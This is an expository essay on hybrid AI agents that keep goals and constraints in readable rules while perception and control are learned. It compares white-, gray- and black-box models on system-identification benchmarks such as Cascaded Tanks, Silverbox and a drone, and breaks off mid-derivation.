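# Hybrid AI agents: transparent safety-critical parts with learned components elsewhere

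## What a hybrid agent is, and why keep part of it transparent

A hybrid AI agent is a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings and has at least one *transparent part* and at least one *learned part*. A person can read the rules of a transparent part and trace its output back to them. A learned part gets its behavior from training, and nobody has written that behavior out as rules. For example, a driverless car is a hybrid agent if a neural network detects pedestrians and a hand-written program decides when to brake.

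Some designers would keep the parts that set the agent's goals and limit its conduct readable, and use learned components for perception and physical skills. They hope people could then check these safety-critical parts in advance without giving up most of what learning has made possible.

### White, gray and black boxes

The terms white-box, black-box and gray-box come from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of physical systems from measurements. A *white-box model* consists of equations or rules that someone wrote from prior knowledge. A *black-box model* is a flexible formula fitted to data, and its internal quantities have no assigned meaning. A *gray-box model* combines known structure with parts fitted to data.

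Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, use the homely case of water warmed by an immersion heater. The input is the voltage across the heater and the output is the temperature of the water. Someone who knows school physics can write

C · dT/dt = V²/R − k · (T − T_room)

where C is the heat that warms the water by one degree, R is the resistance of the heater, and k is the rate at which heat leaks into the room. If all three constants come from data sheets and separate measurements, the model is white. If the modeler trusts the equation but has to estimate k from a temperature log, it is gray. A black-box modeler skips the physics and fits a general function, perhaps a neural network, from recent voltages and temperatures to the next temperature.

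Schoukens and Ljung use the heater to make a narrower point. A linear model from voltage to temperature will fail, because doubling the voltage quadruples the heating power. Knowing this physical relationship, we can fix the problem by giving the same linear model the *squared* voltage as input. The first model has *structural model error*, which remains even with more data because the model's form cannot represent the real system.

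Using prior knowledge has drawbacks, though. Schoukens and Ljung report that industry strongly prefers physical models but often cannot afford them, and that such models can be hard to run in real time. Black-box models are cheap and fast, but they mostly reflect the data they were fitted to. If a network was fitted to heater data between 100 and 150 volts, there is no good reason to trust it at 230. In a gray-box model, a deficiency in the physical part can corrupt the fitted values. Suppose the modeler forgets the heat leak and estimates R from the log. The water warms more slowly than the equation predicts for the true resistance, so the estimate comes out too high. The model's predictions may still look respectable, but the value labeled "resistance" no longer corresponds to any real resistance.

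### The parts of an agent

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't apply to agents in quite the same way as to predictive models, because an agent also has to choose. A white-box model of a heater can be tested against temperature measurements. An agent's goals and prohibitions are decisions made by its designers, so people read them to check whether they match what the designers intended.

It helps to divide the agent into six parts. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste, and the rover's tasks divide among these parts roughly as follows.

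| Part | Its job in the rover | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | turns camera images into statements such as "obstacle ahead" | learned |
| World model | holds the map of drums and high-radiation areas, and predicts where a move will lead | varies between designs |
| Goals | a radiation reading at every waypoint | readable |
| Constraints | a minimum distance from the drums, no collisions | readable |
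| Planning | picks the next waypoint, and another one if the way is blocked | usually readable |
| Skills | drives the wheels along the chosen route | learned |

Luckcuck and colleagues confine machine learning to narrow functions such as vision and leave the rover's main decisions to a rule-based program. An operator could then ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and see the sensor report and rule that caused the detour. An inspector could also ask why it cannot go to some spot beside a drum, and a dry run of the same rules would provide the answer. This is a worked example on paper, and they left building such a system to future work.

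Other designs keep much less of the agent readable. Yann LeCun proposed one as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), it has six modules: a configurator that prepares the others for a task, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, and a short-term memory. The cost module includes an "intrinsic cost", which is hard-wired and cannot be trained. It registers such things as damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, everything except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained network. The readable part is only a scoring rule, and it scores a state of the world that the networks have estimated, so a hard-wired penalty for hitting pedestrians has no effect when perception misses a pedestrian.

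### Four places for the transparent part

Hybrid designs differ less in how much they keep readable than in where they put it.

In the most ambitious arrangement, transparent, readable rules decide what the agent does, while learned components handle perception and carry out the decisions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this arrangement for an autonomous system's executive decisions, on the grounds that engineers can then inspect and verify the choices, which is almost impossible with human decision-makers.

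A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against a stated constraint, then passes, replaces or blocks it. The proposals come from another component, often a learned one that nobody can read. The filter need not contain any account of how to do the task well. It only has to recognize a forbidden action in time and have a safe one to substitute. It can leave the agent's goals as opaque as they were.

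The transparent part can also be the program that calls the learned parts. An ordinary script sets the order of the steps, what input each learned component receives, and what happens to its output. A reader can follow this procedure, but not necessarily how a learned component produces its output. If the script passes the whole problem to a network in a single call, reading the script explains very little about how the problem is solved.

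Finally, the transparent part can be the core of the world model, as in the gray-box heater, where known equations provide the basic prediction and learned components model what the equations leave out. This makes the agent's expectations readable, but another component still has to use them to choose actions, and that component may be a black box.

These placements combine freely. A readable decision-maker can sit on top of a partly physical world model, with a filter below it as insurance.

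### Where the idea came from

Luke Muehlhauser made an early AI safety case for transparency in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He starts from a tension between capability and transparency, quoting Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that methods with high predictive performance, such as neural networks, are usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. Muehlhauser argues that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and he suggests investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones clearer.

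Reading a program's code can reveal failures that random testing may miss. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of the essay *Transparency in safety-critical systems* gives the example of quicksort, a standard program for putting lists in order. Quicksort looks fast on a thousand long random lists, but someone who reads the code can construct a rare list on which the running time grows with the square of the length, and use it to bring down a system. Another commenter replied that serious black-box testing would have found that list too. The reply is probably right about quicksort, whose weakness is well known, but it is less reassuring for a program that nobody has studied before.

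The essay acknowledges that proofs have limits. It quotes Fox, who warned in 1993 that a formally verified design is only as sound as its author's ability to foresee the hazards, and that problems interfacing with external databases and instruments can still occur. It also quotes Bowen and Hinchey on CICS, a large software project often cited as a success for formal methods, where engineers applied those methods to only about a tenth of the system. Concentrating scrutiny on a critical fraction was therefore already familiar in ordinary software.

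Muehlhauser's MIRI essay ends with three open questions. The first is how transparency changes with scale. A logical AI with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a web of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that may not hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A person can at least query the network about some proposition X, which may not be possible with the rules. The second question is whether labels such as "logic-based" predict transparency, since either kind of system can express a probabilistic model of the world. The third is how much of a system's transparency belongs to the system itself and how much depends on the quality of the tools for inspecting it.

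Commenters in the forum discussion questioned whether transparency scales. One objected that querying the network about X assumes that some node means exactly X and that people know which one. Another pointed out that such networks answer plenty of questions that match no single node. Someone else doubted that transparency helps once a system is complex enough, even if its design is clean. The bluntest commenter asked how sure anyone could be that a transparent program would be powerful enough to matter.

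Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, answered the scale question when Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. In his view, high-level rules stay fairly readable as they multiply, but proofs about them scale badly. The aim is therefore to keep the rule-based agent at the top as small as possible, however large the layers beneath it become. He hoped that a good logical language might need only 1,000 rules, or even 100, compared with 100,000 nodes.

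Fisher presented this as a hope and offered no measurement for it. He also acknowledged that his evidence for the spread of such architectures in industry was anecdotal. The answer also moves the difficulty elsewhere, because a hundred rules suffice only if something else has already reduced a camera image to the few terms that the rules mention.

### The belief-desire-intention agent

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe the design as three layers, with hardware at the bottom, continuous control in the middle (such as an autopilot or a neural network), and an agent at the top that makes the discrete choices. The top layer is usually a *belief-desire-intention agent*. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently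 pursuing. The programmer supplies rules that connect them. For example, one rule applies when the agent's goal is to eat and it believes it has money but no food. Under this rule, the agent sets a new goal of going to the shop, buys food, sets a goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. It delegates the walking and the buying to lower layers and takes over again only when a new decision is due or something looks irregular.

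Because the top layer works with a limited stock of yes-or-no statements and not with raw sensor values, a program called a model checker can explore every run of the agent's code under every combination of incoming reports. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use it to check properties such as

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here B means "the agent believes", ◊ means "at some future moment", and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ.

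That formula is entirely about beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say explicitly that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects. In their example, a rescue robot searches a collapsed building, and one can verify that whenever the robot believes it may leave, it also believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. If a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors cannot reach, the robot leaves, and the proof still holds. They treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate question for other methods. This seems fairer to describe as a division of labor than as a dodge, as some would call it, though it leaves out perception, which is probably the harder half of the problem.

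### The case against drawing lines by hand

Many engineers think it is a mistake to divide the task into readable pieces. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a single neural network at the chipmaker NVIDIA to turn the pixels of a front camera directly into steering commands. They used *end-to-end training*, in which the error signal passes through all components together. The training program compared the network's steering command with the human driver's and adjusted every trainable layer to reduce the difference. The network learned to detect the edges of the road, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. After training on about 72 hours of recorded driving, it steered the car for roughly 98 percent of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

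Bojarski and colleagues argue that designers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them easily, and that these goals are not necessarily the best ones for driving. They expect a network free to organize itself to do better eventually, but they did not compare theirs on the same roads with a system that people had divided into separate parts. They also acknowledge that it is impossible to say exactly where perception ends and control begins in their network.

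*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a label. A planner that receives only "pedestrian, four meters ahead" can't tell that the pedestrian is staring at a phone. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, adds that errors compound along a chain of modules and that each module may be optimized for something other than good driving. The same review counts the loss of interpretability as a significant drawback of end-to-end designs, since it makes them harder to debug and their safety harder to guarantee.

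Some designs fall in between. LeCun's modules have names and separate jobs, but Meta AI describes all of them as differentiable, meaning that an error signal can flow back through the whole chain. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* finds that modular driving systems increasingly train their parts jointly, and that this makes them less interpretable. One likely reason, as with the heater's resistance, is that when training rewards only the final result, a signal labeled "distance" can stop representing distance.

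Making a driving model easier to interpret can also improve its driving. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an end-to-end model with a mechanism that forces its learned features to be more diverse. This made the model easier to interpret and notably reduced its infractions in the CARLA driving simulator. But the features are still learned, and they are not rules that an inspector could check against a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough to check.

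### What to measure

The dispute turns on two things that one can look for in any actual system.

An *interface* consists of the signals that pass between two components and the meaning each component is built to assign them. An *interface failure* arises where components meet, and can occur even when each works as tested alone. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a bad path and possibly a collision. The misreading by itself is an ordinary perception error, which any classifier makes at some rate. It becomes an interface failure when the planner treats the report as certain because the signal can't express uncertainty. Kapse also notes that modules make it easier to trace a failure to its source afterwards, but this helps little if every module performed within its own tolerances.

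*Performance cost* is the task performance lost by keeping a part transparent, measured against the best comparable system without that part. If a rover with readable planning completes 90 of 100 patrols and the best learned planner on the same rover completes 95, the performance cost is five patrols. It can be negative when the known structure is right and data is scarce. If the readable system has better sensors, or the learned one has a thousand times the data, the difference in performance is a poor measure of the effect of transparency. Fair comparisons of complete agents are rare for this reason. The cleanest comparisons come from system identification, where engineers have fitted white-box, gray-box and black-box models to the same recordings.

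## White, gray and black boxes compared on system-identification benchmarks

System identification begins with a recording of what went into a system and what came out. For a water tank, this might be the voltage across a pump and the level of the water, logged every few seconds for an hour. The modeler chooses a set of candidate models, usually a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and a computer searches for the numbers that bring the formula's output closest to the recorded one. The usual criterion is least squares:

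θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ ( y(t) − ŷ(t|θ) )², summed over t = 1, …, N

Here y(t) is the measured output at time t, θ is the set of adjustable numbers, ŷ(t|θ) is the model's output with those numbers, and N is the number of samples. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from canceling, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

The last step is validation, in which the modeler runs the fitted model on a second recording, not used in the fit, and measures the error. A common measure is the RMS error, the square root of the mean squared error, which has the same units as the output. Schoukens and Ljung call validation "rather subjective and pragmatic", because the test is whether the model solves the user's problem. If it doesn't, the modeler tries another set of models or runs a better experiment.

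Since the criterion looks only at outputs, one recording can rank a page of physics against a neural network.

### The palette

Schoukens and Ljung arrange models on a palette from "snow-white" to "pit-black", according to how much prior knowledge goes into them.

| Shade | What the modeler supplies | What the data supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-white | all equations and constants | nothing | a tank with known pipe and hole sizes |
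| Off-white | the equations | some physical constants | the same tank with unknown hole sizes |
| Smoke-gray | a rough physical argument | the remaining constants | squared voltage as the input to a heater model |
| Steel-gray | a list of operating conditions | a linear model for each | an aircraft at several speeds and altitudes |
| Slate-gray | a diagram of linear blocks and fixed curves | the contents of each block | a linear machine behind an actuator that saturates |
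| Black | a flexible general formula | nearly everything else | a neural network |
| Pit-black | a measure of similarity between situations | the stored record itself | a forecast copied from the most similar past moment |

A model closer to a white box is not always easier to interpret. Schoukens and Ljung derive the equation of an electric motor from physics, with terms for winding resistance, friction, inertia and the magnetic field. Recordings of voltage and shaft angle determine only two combinations of these quantities, so an engineer who wants the friction coefficient has to measure it separately. A block diagram with enough parallel branches can approximate almost any system in which the effect of past inputs fades, but its blocks then need not correspond to any part of the machine.

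### Structural model error

Structural model error, which more data cannot remove, also affects what the fitted numbers mean.

Suppose the true system is y = u², and the modeler fits a straight line through the origin, ŷ = a·u. With unlimited, noise-free data on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares gives a = 0.75. If the inputs run from 0 to 2, it gives a = 1.5. Both values are exact, but neither is a property of the system, because the fitted slope depends on the input range used in the experiment.

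This is why Schoukens and Ljung insist that the inputs in an experiment should resemble those the model will meet in use. They also warn that the standard formulas underestimate uncertainty when structural error outweighs noise. In the example, a modeler with a million samples could report a very narrow confidence interval around 0.75 and still be wrong by a factor of two on the next data set. They recommend repeating the experiment with different inputs and checking how much the estimate changes.

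### Prediction, simulation and extrapolation

A model can appear excellent or poor depending on how often it receives measured outputs. In one-step *prediction*, it receives the measured output up to the current time and estimates the next value. In *simulation*, it receives only the inputs and bases each estimate on its own earlier estimates.

Prediction is much easier. The water in a tank hardly moves in four seconds, so "the same as last time" is already a good forecast. In simulation, every error becomes part of the starting point for the next step. As a simple illustration, let each step carry over a fraction a of the old error and add a new error d:

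e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d

The error levels off at d/(1 − a) if a is below 1, and keeps growing if a is 1 or more. With a = 0.99, a one-step error d of 0.001 grows to 0.1.

An agent that plans ahead needs something close to simulation, since it can't measure the results of actions it hasn't taken yet. A good one-step score is therefore weak evidence that a model can support planning. Climate models with learned components also need to simulate, over years of simulated time.

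Schoukens and Ljung also say that modelers should avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight fixes the shape of the relationship outside the data. If the relationship is known to be a straight line, two points determine it everywhere, but no number of points determines a general curve in a region without data.

Their demonstration uses the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They fitted a black-box model to one part of a recording and tested it on two others. The inputs in both tests had almost the same peak size and the same mix of frequencies, so comparing only the inputs would not have revealed a problem. But one input drove the oscillator through a much wider range of positions and velocities, and the model's errors were far larger in that test.

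### Cascaded Tanks

In the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, from Uppsala University, a pump lifts water from a reservoir into an upper tank. The water drains through a small hole into a lower tank, and through another hole back into the reservoir. The input is the pump voltage u and the output is the level of the lower tank. Water leaves a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth above it, so the two levels x₁ and x₂ follow, apart from noise,

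dx₁/dt = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u

dx₂/dt = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

A reader can check every term. The pump adds water to the upper tank, and the water that drains through the upper tank's hole flows into the lower tank.

However, these equations set no upper limit on the water level in the tanks. When the pump runs hard for long enough, the real upper tank overflows. Part of the spill lands in the lower tank and the rest goes straight to the reservoir, in proportions that vary partly at random. In the equations, the excess water stays in the upper tank and drains through the hole later.

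Modelers can repair this by capping the levels and adding a term for the spill. One group also added two terms for energy losses in the flow, k₅x₁ and k₆x₂. According to Schoukens and Ljung, this extended model had a simulation error of 1.78 percent on the test recording, against 5.93 percent for the simpler physical model. The error fell by far more than flow losses could account for, because the fitted terms also compensated for other flaws in the model. The equations are still readable, but anyone who takes k₅ as a measure of friction will be misled, as with the heater's fitted resistance.

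Schoukens and Ljung also fitted a black-box model based on a Gaussian process, a flexible method of drawing smooth curves through data. Its simulation error was 4.62 percent, between those of the two physical models. Its one-step prediction error was 0.057 percent, about eighty times smaller, so the model would have seemed almost perfect on that score alone.

The training recording has only 1,024 samples, taken over about 68 minutes. Prior knowledge should help when there is so little data, and the most quoted comparison suggests that it does. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (Moradi, Beintema and colleagues, 2025) lists a test error of 0.19 volts for a gray-box model, compared with 0.37 to 0.59 volts for a linear model and several black-box models.

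Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, explain that the 0.19 comes from a model that joins the tank equations to a Gaussian process. Its error is less than half that of the physical model alone, and less than half that of the best of ten standard methods they ran themselves. They regard this as a key example of an old lesson in the field, that the most successful models combine physics with curve-fitting.

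The gap shrinks when the comparison includes stronger black-box models. *Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (Saiapin and Batselier, August 2026) presents a fully data-driven model that predicts the next level from products of past levels and past voltages. The number of products grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so twenty features for each of ten inputs give about 10 trillion coefficients. A compressed form reduces this to about 2,000. Training on the tanks took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

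| Model | Test error in Moradi and colleagues (V) | In Champneys and colleagues (V) | In Saiapin and Batselier (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank equations plus Gaussian process (gray) | 0.19 | 0.191 | – |
| Gray-box neural network | – | – | 0.221 |
| Physical model with learned additions (gray) | – | – | 0.25 |
| Network with built-in energy accounting (gray) | 0.28 | – | – |
| Continuous-time encoder network (black) | 0.22 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
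| Tensor-network model (black) | – | – | 0.347 |
| Discrete-time encoder network (black) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process alone (black) | – | 0.622 | 0.839 |
| Linear model (black) | 0.59 | 0.588 | – |

Saiapin and Batselier describe their model's accuracy as similar to that of the gray-box models. That seems too favorable, since its error of 0.347 is 57 and 39 percent higher than the gray-box errors of 0.221 and 0.25. But their model is more accurate than most of the other black boxes and can be built without knowledge of tanks.

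The table also shows that such rankings are uncertain. The continuous-time encoder, a black-box network that estimates the system's state from recent measurements and then simulates forward, scores either 0.22, nearly tying with the best gray-box model, or 0.306, clearly behind it. The Gaussian process scores 0.622 or 0.839, depending on who set it up. Moradi and colleagues note that the methods in their list did not all divide the data in the same way. They tuned their own network on the first half of the test recording, which may have improved its score slightly.

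Some of the gray models are also nearly black. Saiapin and Batselier reproduce a scale from the benchmark's website on which 1 is fully white and 10 is fully black. The gray-box network with an error of 0.221 scores 8. The physical model with learned additions scores 5 and is slightly less accurate. An 8 is too opaque for anyone who wants a readable model, so the lowest errors in this record are little evidence of how well a transparent model can perform. On these tanks, adding a modest amount of correct physics helped a flexible model, but a physics-only model that left out the overflow did not have the lowest error.

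### Silverbox

Silverbox is an electronic circuit that behaves like the Duffing oscillator. It tests extrapolation as well as accuracy, because one of its test signals grows beyond the range of the training data.

Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, started from Newton's second law for a weight on an uneven spring:

M·y″ + C·y′ + K·y + c₁y² + c₂y³ = u

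Here y is the displacement and u the applied force. The first three terms describe an ordinary damped spring, and the last two on the left describe how the system departs from one. Because this departure was known to depend only on y, the gray-box model needed 13 parameters. A black-box model of the same order, which allowed every combination of its internal variables up to the third power, needed 37. On new data of the same strength as the training data, the two models had similar errors. The gray-box fit reached its best result after one round of optimization and the black-box fit after 33.

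The readable quantities also stayed steady when Noël and Schoukens repeated the fit with 50 different input signals. The cubic coefficient c₂ varied by only 0.18 percent of its average, although some of the model's raw parameters varied by more than 10 percent. An engineer could therefore report the stiffness of this "spring" with some confidence.

They then compared ten kinds of model on the growing test signal. The gray-box model did slightly worse than two black-box state-space models, and they attribute the gap to the stretch where the signal leaves the training range. This counts somewhat against the view that physical knowledge makes extrapolation safe. They don't explain why the model did worse there. The real circuit may differ slightly from the assumed equation, and a model with more parameters may be able to fit some of that difference.

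Later results on the same kind of test are mixed. Champneys and colleagues report errors for a growing signal with and without the part outside the training range. Including that part raises the error of a Gaussian process from 0.259 to 0.60 millivolts, and that of the discrete-time encoder network from 0.32 to 1.4. Saiapin and Batselier report a rise from 0.368 to 0.881 for their tensor-network model. For a model with a linear core and a separate nonlinear feedback element, which is roughly how the circuit works, they report a rise from 0.257 to 0.334. They credit this model's advantage to prior knowledge.

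A black-box model built from polynomials has the lowest error on the full signal, 0.26 millivolts, in the list of leading results that Champneys and colleagues compiled, even though the previous comparison seems to favor structure. The circuit's irregularity is close to a polynomial, so this black box probably had the right shape by luck or by good judgment. Accuracy outside the data seems to depend on whether the formula keeps the right shape there. Physical knowledge is one way to arrive at such a formula and, unlike luck or good judgment, it gives a reason to expect success in advance.

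Noël and Schoukens ran a second test, on a steel beam with a thin, flexible section at one end. The gray-box model used 35 parameters and the black-box model 99. Their errors were comparable except in a narrow band of frequencies near the beam's resonance, which is usually the band engineers care most about. There, the simpler, more readable gray-box model had about 1.8 times the error of the black-box model.

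### A small drone over half a second

A quadrotor is closer to an agent than a water tank is, and errors in simulating it accumulate faster. For *NanoBench*, Ullah and Baca (2026) recorded 172 flights of a palm-sized drone with a motion-capture system accurate to within a millimeter. Each model received the drone's starting state and motor commands and had to simulate the next 50 steps (half a second). The learned models were trained on flights designed to shake the drone at many frequencies, and all models were tested on different flights, in which it followed shapes such as circles and stars.

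The physics model used the standard equations for a rigid body, with fixed constants. A feedforward network and a recurrent network each learned to predict how the state changes. In the hybrid, a network learned to correct the physics model's output. A naive baseline predicted no change in the state.

| Model | Position error after 1 step (mm) | After 10 steps (mm) | After 50 steps (mm) | Sum over 50 steps (m) |
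|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.3 | 26.5 | 636 | 10.96 |
| Physics plus learned correction | 3.6 | 12.1 | 262 | 4.41 |
| Feedforward network | 4.5 | 44.5 | 228 | 5.68 |
| Recurrent network | 5.8 | 33.2 | 256 | 5.92 |
| No change | 5.7 | 58.5 | 287 | 7.39 |

The last column sums the average position errors over all 50 steps, so the hybrid's 4.41 meters averages about 9 centimeters per step. The physics model is by far the most accurate at one step but diverges after about 15. The hybrid has the lowest total, though the feedforward network is more accurate from around step 30.

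Ullah and Baca attribute the physics model's collapse to small thrust errors that compound over time, but their figures suggest that the thrust error was not so small. After one step of a hundredth of a second, the model's velocity is off by 0.051 meters per second, which implies an acceleration error of about 5.1 meters per second squared, or about half the acceleration due to gravity. If that error persists for half a second, the position will be off by ½ × 5.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.64 meters, almost exactly the 636 millimeters they report. The same formula gives about 26 millimeters after ten steps, which is also close to the value in the table.

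So a roughly constant error in thrust could account for nearly all of the divergence. After one step, the error has not had time to show in the position. An off-white model, with the same equations and a thrust constant fitted to the training flights, might have done much better, but NanoBench doesn't include one. The physics model also did not model how the motors turn the drone, and kept its rate of rotation constant. Because of these two flaws, the result is weak evidence against readable equations, though it is a good reason to calibrate them.

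The hybrid's position error is low, but its velocity error, summed over the 50 steps, is 26.7 meters per second, compared with 16.9 for the feedforward network, 12.0 for the recurrent network and 9.4 for simply assuming that nothing changes. The low position error also does not show whether the network only corrected the physics or relearned part of what the equations already covered.

### Whether more data closes the gap

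If prior knowledge mainly makes up for missing data, its advantage should fade as recordings get longer. Gernandt, Roschkowski and Cherifi (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, tested how error falls with data, model size and computing effort. The simplest curve of this kind is

L(r) = α + β·r^δ, with δ < 0

where r is the amount of the resource, α is the error that remains however much of it one adds, and δ sets how fast the rest shrinks. Many of their curves needed one or more "breaks", points where the slope changes.

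The researchers launched more than 63,000 training runs on three simulated systems: a pair of springs, a magnetically levitated ball and an electric motor. For each system, they compared networks with three degrees of built-in structure. The first could learn any relationship. The second assumed that the input has a proportional effect. The third was *port-Hamiltonian*, meaning that its equations track energy, so the model can store, lose or receive energy but never create it.

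With equal amounts of data, the three usually had similar errors. Sometimes one was ten times better than another, but none was consistently ahead. This similarity is surprising because all three simulated systems fit the port-Hamiltonian form exactly, which is the best case for that structure. But the data also favored the unstructured network, since they had no noise and included every internal variable. Energy accounting is also a weak form of knowledge. The port-Hamiltonian model still learned its functions with neural networks, so the study does not show how a few correct equations with fitted constants would have compared.

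Data mattered more than model size. Errors often stopped falling at around a thousand parameters, which is tiny for a neural network. But on the real Silverbox recordings, the error was still falling when Gernandt and colleagues had used all of the roughly 64,000 training samples. For one type of network, their fitted error curve is almost flat up to about 700 samples, drops steeply until about 4,400, and then declines more slowly, roughly halving each time the data quadruples.

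These thresholds don't carry over to Cascaded Tanks, which is a different system. Still, 1,024 samples may well be in the range where more data would help a black box most, and a few more hours of recording could shrink the gray-box lead. Nobody can be sure from the existing data. Gernandt and colleagues found that the curve for the spring system changed slope at about 10,000 samples, so no one could have forecast the later improvement from smaller experiments.

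More data of the same kind also doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. The encoder network that did so badly at the end of the growing Silverbox signal had tens of thousands of training samples available, but they didn't cover the strongest signals. Additional data would have to come from the missing conditions, which are easy to create for a circuit on a bench but may be accidents in the case of a vehicle.

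### Predicting a system and choosing what it should do

For an agent's world model, these results support keeping known equations and letting learned components correct them, particularly when data is scarce. The benefit depends on someone calibrating the equations and finding out where they fail. The results also suggest that built-in structure can improve performance or reduce it only slightly, though the most accurate gray-box models are often not very readable.

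The benchmarks provide much less evidence about goals and constraints. In each one, a sensor measured the correct output, the y(t) in the least-squares formula. There is no comparable measurement of what goals an agent should have. Recordings of human behavior can substitute for one, as they did for NVIDIA's steering network, but they include people's mistakes, so someone still has to decide which behavior to imitate.

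Even in system identification, the modeler must decide which errors matter, because the data can't determine this. The modeler can then weight the criterion to reduce those errors at the expense of others. On the drone, the hybrid is the best model for predicting position but a poor one for predicting speed. More flights would not settle which of the two matters. Likewise, a good model of the tanks can predict that the upper one will overflow in three minutes, but the 1,024 samples contain no information about how serious that would be.

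## Physics-plus-network models in which the network takes over the known part

When a network corrects a physics model, as on the NanoBench drone, it can take over much of what the physics model already explained. The combined model's accuracy may not reveal this.

The usual design is additive:

dx/dt = F_p(x) + F_a(x)

Here x is the state of the system, F_p is a readable equation with a few constants to estimate, and F_a is a neural network. For a swinging pendulum, F_p might be the textbook equation without friction, and the designer hopes F_a will learn the friction. Training adjusts both terms together until their sum matches the recorded motion.

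The recording constrains only the sum of the equation's and the network's contributions. If the true pull on the pendulum is 10 units, the model fits equally well whether the equation supplies 10 and the network 0, the equation 0 and the network 10, or the equation 25 and the network −15.

*Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for controllers of precision machines, which compute the motor force for a planned movement by adding the outputs of a physics formula and a network. In one example, the correct command is 2r, where r is the planned position, and r is positive and increasing throughout the training data. The network contains a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. A formula of 7r with a network output of −5r fits the data perfectly, and so does a formula of 0 with a network output of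 2r. When r is negative, the unit outputs zero, so the two controllers command 7r and 0 instead of 2r.

The same thing happened in a simulated machine with a mass of 5, damping of 1, no spring, and extra friction at low speeds that the formula left out. Plain least-squares training estimated the mass as 6.90, the damping as 25.91 and the spring stiffness as 6.30. The controller performed well on movements like those in the training data because the network canceled most of what the formula commanded, but this cancellation failed on faster movements. The formula fitted alone had missed the friction but extrapolated well, so adding the network removed the controller's most useful property, its ability to extrapolate.

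### Keeping the network small

An obvious remedy is to make the network do as little as possible. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, call their version APHYNITY:

minimize ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a reproducing every recorded trajectory

The double bars stand for the network's overall size, measured across the recorded states. Since the equation and the network must sum to the true dynamics F, the network must equal F − F_p, and its size is the distance between F and the chosen equation F_p. Minimizing that size therefore means choosing the readable equation closest to F. If we picture the possible equations as a straight line and F as a point beside it, only one point on the line is closest to F. Yin and colleagues prove that the split between equation and network is unique whenever each possible F has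 exactly one nearest readable equation. Most forms a modeler would write meet this condition. If the readable equation can express F completely, the network shrinks to zero.

They tested the method on three simulated systems, each time omitting something from the equation.

| System | Omitted from the equation | Error in the constants, equation alone | Error in the constants, with APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
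| Reaction and diffusion | the reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Wave | damping | 10.4% | 0.31% |
| Pendulum | friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

The constants improve because they no longer have to compensate for the omitted effect, as the heater's fitted resistance did. A large correction from the network is also a sign that the equation is incomplete. On the pendulum, the correction's squared size was 132 when the equation lacked friction and 8.5 when the equation was complete.

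Joint training without the penalty still reduced the error in the reaction–diffusion constants to 6.4 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the penalty. Kon and colleagues note that plain least squares can happen to find a sensible division between the physics and the network, depending on the network's starting values. However, a good fit does not show whether it has found one.

### When training also chooses the equation

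*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) drops APHYNITY's assumption that the form of the equation is already known. The modeler supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, and training selects a few. To keep the number of terms small, training adds a *sparsity penalty* proportional to the absolute size of each coefficient. The projection argument no longer holds with this penalty.

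Their counterexample has a truth that is simply the sum of two library terms, φ₁ + φ₂. The terms are unrelated over the data, so each can be treated separately. Let w be the readable coefficient of a term and g the amount of the same term that the network supplies. With a size penalty of 1 and a sparsity penalty of 0.5, training minimizes

(1 − w − g)² + g² + 0.5·|w|

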